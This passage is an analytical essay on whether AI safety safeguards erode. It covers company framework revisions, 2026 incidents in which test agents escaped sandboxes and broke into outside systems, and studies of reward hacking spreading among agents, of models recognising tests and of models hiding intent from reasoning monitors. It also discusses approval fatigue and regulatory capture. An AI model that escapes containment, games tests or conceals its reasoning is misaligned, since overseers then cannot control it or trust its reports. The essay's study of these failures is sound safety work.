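If nobody would have kept the promise, it was a weak safeguard, and dropping it did little to change the danger. Still, a company that broke the promise would have faced public embarrassment and perhaps scrutiny from a regulator. A company that admits to high risk in a Risk Report is unlikely to face the same consequences.

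By the test that Barkett and colleagues propose, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy counts mostly as normalization, since Anthropic says competition was the main reason for the change. But Anthropic could have recognized the problem of incentives through experience with the old policy, which would count as learning, so a single revision can be both.

Anthropic has revised the policy several more times since February. Zhu checked the first revision, in April, and found that 56 of 61 commitments stayed the same, four became weaker and one was new. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

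### OpenAI and the clauses about competitors

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. The second version allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI listed this change in its summary of the revision but did not mention there that it had also made optional an earlier commitment to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models.

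Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. In the Navy's submarine program, by contrast, either the safety office or the technical authority can hold up certification until its objection is resolved.

Google DeepMind added a similar provision in September 2025, which lets it consider how much risk a model adds beyond competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. Three leading companies have now written or broadened clauses that tie their safeguards to their rivals', as Barkett and colleagues would expect under normalization. These clauses could plausibly lead to collective decline, because each company can cite the others to justify weakening its own safeguards. Their existence does not show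 that any company has used one to release a model with fewer safeguards.

### Counting the changes

Zhu's study is the most systematic attempt to measure which way the frameworks are moving. It follows individual commitments through 12 revisions and asks whether each one became stronger or weaker, for example because "will" turned into "may" or because a number disappeared. Some of the results are:

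| Revision | Weakened or removed | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Meta, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

Across the 12 revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them, or moved them to another document. In 2023, no company had yet had to apply its rules to a very dangerous model, and many of the later changes made the rules less precise. Google DeepMind dropped an example that defined a substantial speedup of AI research as a doubling. Meta replaced "do not release" for high-risk models with permission to release them once safeguards have reduced the risk. xAI dropped a numerical limit on how often its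 model may be dishonest in a test.

The 75% figure depends on how Zhu counts changes. It leaves out 173 new commitments, and counting them all as strengthening would lower the weakened share to about 48%. Zhu also counts a commitment as weaker if it became stronger in one way and weaker in another. Without those cases, the 75% figure falls to 70%. Every change has the same weight, so Microsoft's decision to discuss improvements to its framework every 12 months instead of every six counts as much as Meta's change to its rule on releases.

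The coding also needs to be checked, because Claude models did most of it and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Different models mostly agreed on the direction of a change, but a human might disagree with all of them. Zhu also thanks Barkett for early discussion of the project, so the two papers are not entirely independent evidence.

Even with these reservations, companies have weakened existing commitments more often than they have strengthened them. The trend does not seem to be accelerating. The share of weakened commitments was 78% in revisions before 2026 and 72% in those since, and the latest revisions by Meta and Google DeepMind strengthened more existing commitments than they weakened.

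Zhu also checked whether each change appeared in the company's own summary. About 30% of the changes did not appear at all, and for another 34% the company named only the general topic. Companies did not clearly announce 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. If naming the topic counts as an announcement, those figures fall to 33% and 30%, so companies were vaguer about weakened commitments but omitted them only slightly more often. This matters for drift because someone who reads only the latest version will judge the next change against the weaker rule.

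*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that the starting points were low too. It scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest at 34%. A company that combined the best practices already in use across the 12 would have scored 54%. The paper also found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification.

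All these studies measure written promises, which can change without any change in daily work. A company might still follow a rule after deleting it, or ignore one that is still in its policy. We have to look at what companies did when something went wrong to learn about their practices.

### Missed warnings in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into computer systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) reconstruct what OpenAI knew and when in *Deviant Machines*. An internal team noticed problematic behavior in late May, but its report did not get an adequate response, and testing resumed after a partial fix. On July 4 the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, and four days later the activity started again. The break-in happened between July 10 and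 12. Hugging Face made it public on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20.

This is good evidence for what Barkett and colleagues call structural secrecy, because people inside OpenAI had seen the trouble more than six weeks before the break-in. It is weaker evidence that a safeguard had eroded, because OpenAI seems never to have extended the missing safeguard to these tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and not covered every run in which models used tools. The test also ran without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its products. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

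Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models reached real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a partner had misconfigured the tests. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not flagged the behavior, and its first search of the records missed one of the four incidents. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward that belief.

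Commercial pressure cannot be the whole explanation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar problem in July, when models took unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 test runs. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off some of the safeguards in the public versions. Researchers may have to remove such restrictions to find out what a model can do. But then the test environment has to be safer than the product, and at all three organizations it was not safe enough.

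Lemieux and Abouzeid compare the weeks before OpenAI's outage to Turner's incubation period, but they say normalization of deviance "remains a hypothesis". They argue that one episode per organization is not enough to show repeated acceptance of deviance, and that the record of decisions is too short to test the idea.

Their caution is justified. NASA's engineers repeatedly and formally accepted O-ring damage, while the public record from OpenAI shows a warning that did not lead to enough action. This could reflect acceptance, but also confusion, overwork or a badly routed message. The sample also includes only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, so we don't know how many tests ran under the same conditions and ended well.

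### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's response was substantial. Right after the break-in, it stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. In August it announced that it had also paused, for two weeks, reinforcement learning (training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold.

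The company gave two reasons: the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its framework. Both are information about safety. The new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used.

One new rule addresses the burden of proof that Barkett and colleagues worry about. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical boundary, the staff on duty are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Whoever wants to continue therefore has to show that it is safe. On the night before *Challenger*'s launch, NASA's managers had instead demanded that those who wanted to delay prove that launching was unsafe.

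Critics thought OpenAI should have stopped earlier. In July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported the view that the company might already have crossed its own red line. OpenAI's framework requires it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. OpenAI decided on August 7 that Astra might be Critical and confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. Between those dates, it kept many Astra projects paused but allowed others to run under its strictest security rules.

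Whether that was a halt depends on how one reads "specified". OpenAI may have complied if it only had to write down adequate standards, but the projects that continued are harder to defend if the standards had to be working first. Because the rule permits both readings, outsiders can't easily hold the company to it.

OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. Anthropic, too, had rewritten its policy shortly before the more demanding parts would have applied. Rewriting a rule just as it starts to bind could be drift, but that is also when a company has most reason to notice that the rule is badly written. One can tell the two apart by checking whether the new version still requires the difficult things the old one did.

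According to Axios, Anthropic responded to OpenAI's announcement by saying that its own commitment had not changed and that its safeguards prevented the kind of behavior that might require such a pause. The claim about safeguards seems to conflict with the incidents Anthropic had disclosed less than three weeks earlier, although those incidents occurred in tests that ran without the safeguards it uses in its products.

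OpenAI paused work a second time in the fall. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet despite new controls. If OpenAI had come to regard such escapes as normal, we would expect a milder reaction the second time. Instead, it stopped more kinds of work than it had in the August pause, though for a little less time.

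On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any major reinforcement learning run. In November the company described tighter rules for each stage from research to public release. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the main points are that OpenAI trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

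### Applying the test

The main changes at the two companies line up as follows:

| Date | Change | Direction | Reason or trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic softens its promise to pause | Looser | Anthropic did not announce the change |
| April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust safeguards if a rival lacks them | Looser | Competitors' releases |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Looser | Competition, and bad incentives in the old policy |
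| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses training and expands monitoring | Tighter | A break-in and test results |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training and testing | Tighter | A model's access to the internet |

Competition was part of the reason AI companies loosened their rules in the cases where the trigger is known, and they tightened rules in response to safety information. This supports both halves of the test. The companies seem to learn or drift depending on what has just happened, so asking which of the two they are doing may be the wrong question. The drug companies in Haunschild and colleagues' study behaved similarly, testing more after a serious error and less as time passed.

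The loosened rules were mostly promises about more dangerous future models, while OpenAI's tighter rules govern what its staff do today. A company could therefore have better safeguards now than in 2024 but be less committed to strengthening them for the next generation of models.

Five events at two companies cannot establish a pattern, and I don't expect the companies' stated reasons to be complete. But OpenAI has described the pressure on its own new rules. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company says that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage and that a company holding back alone can fall behind, and it wants all developers to accept the same limits. Anthropic used nearly the same argument in February to explain dropping a commitment.

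### A baseline that is short and moving

Whether safety practices have eroded depends on the starting point. Safeguards have clearly grown since 2022, when no AI company had a frontier safety framework. Twelve companies have since published one, and California and the European Union now attach legal duties to these documents. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework to explain how its practices fit the new laws. But since the first version of each framework, existing commitments have more often weakened. The size of the change at Alaska Airlines similarly depended on which greasing schedule was used as the starting point.

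Safety margins can also shrink because models become more capable. A test environment that could contain the models of 2023 may not contain those of 2026, even if its safeguards are unchanged. This would be a real increase in danger, but not safety decay in the strict sense, which requires safeguards to weaken. A company can therefore tighten its rules every year and still not keep up with its models' growing capabilities.

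Three years is a short time to detect drift. The decisions about *Challenger*'s boosters that Vaughan followed stretched over eight years, and at Alaska Airlines more than a decade passed between the first greasing schedule in the records and the crash. The next few years will be more informative if somebody records the right things. OpenAI's new rules produce some useful numbers, such as the share of training runs under monitoring, the number of serious alerts, and how often staff paused work because they could not rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company began in November to let four outside groups examine its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. If these groups published those figures after a year without an incident, outsiders could see whether OpenAI had kept up its costly monitoring through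 a quiet period.

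## Do technical safeguards on AI models wear out?

AI companies also rely on alignment safeguards, technical measures meant to keep a model acting as intended or to reveal when it does not. Some of these are part of the model itself. For example, training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its responses. If nobody alters the file that stores them, the weights will be the same in ten years, so a model does not lose its training while it sits unused.

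The safeguards can still fail later. Somebody may retrain the model, or people may start using it in ways its developers never tested. The tests may become less informative as models improve, and the people who approve a model's actions may stop checking them closely.

### Further training

Companies often adapt a finished model to a particular job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the examples are harmless. Newer studies confirm that this can happen, but the size and even the direction of the effect vary.

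In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six small open models on 1,000 harmless questions and answers in one of nine languages. Counting repeats and variations, they compared 357 models, giving each one 440 harmful requests in English and in the language it was fine-tuned in.

After training in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese. In English, it barely changed after English training and usually became stricter after training in another language. A company that tested it only in English would have missed the increase. The smallest model complied with fewer harmful requests after most of the training, but it also complied with fewer harmless ones, so it had probably become worse overall rather than safer.

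In a study of somewhat larger models, *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning did not consistently raise or lower safety. Across 235 versions fine-tuned on ordinary conversations, safety fell by an average of 2.58 points on a 100-point scale, which was not statistically significant. The fine-tuning method mattered more, as adding small trainable parts inside the model usually preserved safety, while training a prefix that goes in front of every prompt more often reduced it. In a smaller test with 96 models fine-tuned on coding tasks, the drop in safety was statistically significant.

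Fine-tuning can damage a model's safeguards, but not through gradual wear, which would get worse with more training. Taraghi and colleagues found that extra passes through the training data made no consistent difference, and the effects that Hawkins and colleagues measured were strongest after one pass, not three. The damage is an accidental result of one event, and a test straight afterward can find it.

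Damage to a model's safeguards may also be easy to repair. *SafeTune* (2026) presents tools for finding and fixing it. In one case, fine-tuning a small model on 8,000 consultations between doctors and patients reduced the share of harmful requests it refused from 87.0% to 57.5%. Adjusting the weights layer by layer moved the refusal rate back toward its original level in under five seconds and hardly changed the model's score on medical questions.

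The three newer studies used only small open models, which anyone can download and adapt. A company that retrains its own leading model can repeat the safety training and tests each time, so its risk may be much lower. The risk is greatest when one organization does the safety training and another fine-tunes the model without checking the result.

### Agents that copy one another

A model can also behave differently because its work has changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use agents, including the company's coding tool, Claude Code. From late September 2025 to early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models cannot fully explain it. People were probably also trusting the tool with more ambitious tasks. Safety tests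 based on short tasks would not cover these longer ones.

Agents increasingly work in teams too, and can pick up bad habits from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests, and agents could report the faulty test instead.

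Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, whose weights never changed. Its behavior depended heavily on what it saw of other agents' work:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agent's work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat that an audit had later reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

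The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The jump to 94% is too large to dismiss, and it recalls NASA's O-rings, where each accepted case of damage became a precedent for the next. Agents often gave the earlier acceptance as their reason for copying the cheat. Vaid also offers the simpler explanation that agents saw working code in the cheat after every honest attempt had failed. This would help explain why many agents copied even rejected cheats.

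Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbors. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, that share reached only 12%. On another problem no agents cheated, so the spread depends greatly on the task.

Starting a fresh agent also largely broke the habit. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. A company can start a new agent in seconds, whereas an organization cannot replace its whole staff between tasks. However, an accepted cheat could stay for years in a shared record that outlasts the agents, such as a code library.

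These experiments do not show how often cheating starts in ordinary use, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every problem had a faulty test that a model could pass only by cheating. Not all models behave this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

### Tests that models recognize

Safety tests are useful only if a model behaves in them as it would in real use. A model that can distinguish tests from real use might behave well only when tested, or take a risk during a test because it treats the situation as unreal.

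In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind each record was. They then paired test records with real-use records and scored each model by how often it rated the test record as more test-like. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment 1.

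The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed developers did best:

| Developer | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Anthropic's figures exaggerate the trend because the oldest model compared was from its smallest line and the newest was from a larger one. All the scores also depend on where the records of real use came from. Li and colleagues found that models judged records of Claude's work to be more like real use than records of other models' work, so the scores partly measured writing style.

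A model that can recognize a test when asked may not notice one unprompted and act on it. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models would notice by themselves. But they cite research in which changing a model's internal signs of test awareness changed its safety-related behavior, so the ability is a reason for concern.

A test that worked on the models of 2024 would still work on those models today, so the test itself has not deteriorated. It loses value because newer models are better at recognizing it. Developers can replace the test, and scores like these can help them decide which tests to replace first.

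### Reasoning that reveals less

Another way to check a model is to read its reasoning trace, the text it writes while working through a problem. These traces have exposed a good deal of cheating, because models often wrote down what they planned to do. But developers can spoil this safeguard by misusing it.

Vaid summarizes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor could detect cheating on coding tasks by reading models' reasoning traces. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, heavily trained models kept cheating but learned to hide their intention in their reasoning. In 2026 Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found that concealment can arise even when training penalizes only a model's final actions, and that it can carry over to tasks the model has not seen. Leaving the traces out of the reward may therefore not be enough to keep them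 reliable for monitoring.

Reasoning traces can also become less useful because models need them less. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Two comparisons are weak evidence of a trend, but both are consistent with models doing more of their reasoning outside the trace, where monitors can't read it.

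Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, no longer aims for a full account of how models work and now concentrates on research that could improve safety within about 18 months. One approach is to translate a model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and answering, into ordinary text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool for this. According to Lindsey, such tools now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

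That caution seems right, because training models to produce harmless-looking readings on these monitors might repeat the mistake developers made with reasoning traces. The readings are most reliable as evidence if developers keep them out of training, which takes discipline when a reading reveals a fault somebody wants to fix quickly.

### Approval by habit

Many AI agents ask a person for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention.

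In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic concludes that people change how they oversee Claude Code as they gain experience. They move from checking each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%.

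This is plausible, but the interruptions are weaker evidence than they appear. People who have turned approvals off can no longer stop a bad command by refusing it, only by interrupting, so interruptions would rise somewhat even if people were no more watchful. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasizes how small the increase was. People who keep using a tool for hundreds of sessions may also have differed from the others at the start. Still, the study shows that counting approvals alone would exaggerate the loss of oversight.

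A direct test of attention gave worse results. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks and approved or refused commands. In each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

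An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did equally well however long the session had lasted. The testers refused only six commands that the check would have allowed, so adding a tester to the check would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automated check the default, and the testers were not risking their own code. Testers who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 requests, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop. The safeguard was also poor from the start, which is perhaps more important than the drop. Even fresh testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands.

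Claude Code users accept 97% of requests to run a single action, but they reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The high acceptance rate does not prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless, but it does mean that they almost never gain anything by reading one closely. They seem to consider plans more carefully because a plan gives them a real decision to make.

Fatigue within a session may pass by the next morning, like the drop in handwashing when a hospital ward is busy. Changes to the settings last longer. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. These rules resemble the longer greasing intervals at Alaska Airlines, because each one saves a little time and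 then stays in force without another decision.

### Safeguards that got better

Automated checks can have blind spots, but developers can improve them faster than they can change the habits of thousands of users. Before Anthropic changed the default, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for safety, spent two weeks attacking the automated check. Anthropic then strengthened it, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting, and Apollo tested it again with attacks new to Anthropic. The strengthened check caught about half of the attacks the old version would have missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version would have caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The new default also sets aside the broadest rules users had written, which reverses some of the gradual loosening.

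Such work has to continue because attackers also learn. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company completed an automated system for finding weaknesses in the filters that block help with biological weapons. The system was meant to find at least as much as all the outside participants in the company's bug bounty program, which rewards people for reporting such weaknesses. Such a system could make regular inspection much cheaper.

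Whether newer models are safer is harder to establish. Vaid notes that other researchers found Claude Opus 4.7 copying teammates' cheats far more often than a rival model, whereas Opus 5.5 never did so in Vaid's experiments. This might reflect better training, but the two studies used different tasks. OpenAI's newer models were not consistently better than its older ones. When agents could not see an accepted cheat, 9% of those running the older GPT-4.1 cheated, compared with 44% and 17% for two versions of GPT-5.6. These differences don't fit a law that safeguards must get worse, or a law that they must improve.

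### Which of these resembles organizational decay?

Suppose a company kept the same model, tasks and tests for a year. The model's refusals would not weaken, because nobody would retrain it, and the tests would be as informative about it in December as in January. New agents would start each task without the habits of earlier ones, unless their shared records included a cheat that had been accepted. But the people approving commands would probably pay less attention after months of harmless requests, and they would have written more rules to let commands run without their approval.

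Routine approval is therefore the closest match to organizational decay. It gets worse even when the technology stays the same, for the reason Rasmussen gave about defenses in hazardous plants. Neglecting them saves effort and usually has no visible effect. Cheating spreads among agents in a similar way, as accepted violations become precedents, but the evidence so far covers single tasks, not years. Retraining and outdated tests cause problems when models change, so a company can deal with them by testing again whenever it alters a model or releases a new one. It also needs to check people's attention when nothing has changed.

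Attention is also unusually easy to measure. Suppose a company's staff caught 17% of planted commands early in a session and 5% late in one. The company would need about 110 planted commands at each stage to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large company could gather that much data in a few days, without waiting for an accident.

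## How could an AI oversight institution last for decades?

An outside inspector could plant dangerous commands at an AI company every few months and count how many its staff catch. But inspectors work for organizations too, and their budgets can shrink and their attention can fade. Governments faced this problem earlier with nuclear waste, some of which will stay dangerous for longer than any government has lasted.

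### Guarding nuclear waste

Todd La Porte, one of the Berkeley researchers who studied high-reliability organizations, addressed this problem with Ann Keller in *Assuring Institutional Constancy* (1996). An organization has institutional constancy if it stays faithful to its mission, and to the work that mission requires, while its staff, leaders and political surroundings change. The paper lists eight conditions for this.

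Four conditions concern political will. The organization needs a formal goal of keeping to the spirit of the original agreement, leaders who keep restating that goal, norms that experienced staff pass on to new staff, and strong pressure from regulators and watchdog groups. The other four concern capacity. The organization needs skilled people who are rewarded for this work, money to pass on their knowledge, analysis of how present decisions affect the distant future, and the ability to detect failures early and repair them.

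These are informed guesses, because nobody has guarded nuclear waste for centuries. The United States has several decades of experience with its old nuclear weapons sites. Applegate and Dycus (1998), in *Institutional Controls or Emperor's Clothes?*, wrote that the Department of Energy must manage as many as 81 contaminated sites. The National Research Council's *Long-Term Institutional Management of U.S. Department of Energy Legacy Waste Sites* (2000) concluded that only a few sites could become clean enough for unrestricted use.

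The National Research Council warned of an "atrophy of vigilance" at such places. Long success makes people complacent, and when money is short, organizations cut monitoring that has not yet found anything. Its example was the *Exxon Valdez*, which spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, after tankers had used the port more than 8,000 times over more than a decade without a catastrophe. By the usual 95% standard, 8,000 safe voyages rule out only a risk above about 1 in 2,700 per voyage. At that port's traffic levels, the record was still consistent with a disaster about every four years.

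Congress also cannot bind its successors. It passed a carefully negotiated law on nuclear waste in 1982, then made two major changes within ten years, both through last-minute additions to legislation. One made Yucca Mountain in Nevada the preferred site for the first permanent repository. The other ended guaranteed federal funding for Nevada's own research on the site's suitability, which weakened an independent check. In 2009 the Obama administration withdrew funding for Yucca Mountain, as Noema's *What America Owes The Nuclear Future* recounts.

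The one deep repository that did open, in New Mexico, leaked radioactive material in February 2014, after 15 years of operation. The U.S. Department of Energy (2019) blamed flaws in the ventilation system, compounded by the "degradation of key safety management programs and safety culture". Poor design and later decay both contributed, as in many of the famous accidents.

The federal office that oversees the cleanup has since lost much of its staff. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) reports that it shrank from 1,272 people to 856 in two years and ended the 2025 fiscal year with 45% of its positions vacant. Fourteen nuclear engineers left that year and 19 remained. Understaffing had already contributed to delays and workplace accidents by 2024, when GAO made ten recommendations. The office agreed with all ten, but they were still open in March 2026.

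About three-quarters of those who left in 2025 did so through a single government resignation program. In the upkeep model, this sudden loss was closer to the earthquake than to the yearly loss of half a unit, and an institution built only to resist gradual erosion would not have withstood it.

The physical sites are in better condition than the staffing. The American Nuclear Society's *GAO* (2026) reports that about 80% of the office's facilities were in good or very good condition in June 2025. The same audit found a smaller problem that would be easy to fix. The office had listed 19 maintenance projects that could save about $120 million, but it had not explained the benefits of its unfunded maintenance to Congress. An agency funded by yearly votes has to keep justifying maintenance, even when nothing has gone wrong.

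The US program has come closer to meeting La Porte and Keller's condition on outside scrutiny than any of their other conditions. Auditors found the problems and published them, but they could not make anyone fill the posts.

### Do regulators grow old?

In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein argued that regulators pass through gestation, youth, maturity and old age. Public anger leads to the creation of an agency, which at first regulates aggressively. The public then loses interest while the industry keeps paying attention, and the agency comes to depend on the industry for information and support. In old age it mainly protects the companies it was supposed to control. Political scientists call this outcome regulatory capture.

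If Bernstein was right, an AI regulator would have a limited useful life whatever its designers did. But some of the best-known evidence for this claim is very thin. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, trace it to a letter that Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railroad president in 1892. Olney advised him not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal regulator of railroads, because the older such a commission got, "the more inclined" it would be to take the railroads' view. Bernstein quoted the letter, and others have repeated it since. However, the commission was only five years old in 1892, so Olney was making a prediction, and he had a reason to make the commission sound harmless.

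Carpenter and Moss think that observers diagnose capture too easily, often after a disaster such as the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. They compare this with convicting a son of his father's murder because neighbors heard the two quarrel a few days earlier. The quarrel makes him a reasonable suspect but doesn't prove he did it. They also criticize an argument that large textile firms supported a rule on cotton dust because it kept competitors out. Firms that have already paid to comply may want a rule to stay, but rules also survive through inertia or because the public likes them.

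Weingast (1978) tested the life cycle more directly. He worked out how much money Congress would give agencies under different theories of regulation, then compared these predictions with several agencies' actual budgets. The budgets showed the influence of groups other than the regulated producers, which counted against the life cycle. He called the results tentative, and they supported a theory of his own.

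The Civil Aeronautics Board is a more vivid exception to Bernstein's theory. It had controlled US airline fares and routes since 1938, to the benefit of the established airlines, and under the theory it should have kept protecting them. Instead, in the late 1970s, its chairman, Alfred Kahn, began opening the industry to competition and supported the law that led to the board's abolition.

Moss and Carpenter conclude in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that capture varies in degree and kind between agencies. Bernstein's mechanism could therefore operate without following his timetable. Depending on the industry for information is a danger to an agency at any age, and AI regulators start out heavily dependent because most of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that build them.

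Capture can also happen without a deal or a change of policy. Schulich School of Business' *How Organizations Slowly Change Over Time* (2021) describes a theory by Maxim Voronov, Mary Ann Glynn and Klaus Weber in which small, unchallenged departures from routine gradually redefine a job. An AI inspector might accept a company's summary of its logs one busy month because the full logs are too long to read. If colleagues do the same, new recruits will learn that inspecting means reading summaries. The theory explains how this could happen but doesn't establish how often it does.

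### Who oversees AI in late 2026

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Companies that build the most advanced models have had to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this on August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale in the EU and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it can also fine a company just for refusing to answer questions.

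The Commission soon had reason to use these powers, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office reportedly found them insufficient. In October it sent formal requests about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies as of December 6 and could open a formal investigation that month or in January.

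The law exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the lawyers are right, the law doesn't cover the testing during which the escapes occurred. That flaw would have been there from the start, like the missing rule on *Challenger*'s O-rings, and upkeep would not fix it.

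A shortage of staff could weaken the EU's oversight over time. Only the AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites an assessment by the think tank Pour Demain that the office's planned staff and budget look inadequate, and that it will need at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

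The other is amendment, which has already postponed the separate rules for high-risk uses of AI from August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, August 2028. The delay shows that European lawmakers, like Congress, can change a protection before it takes effect, though it did not affect the Commission's powers over the most advanced models.

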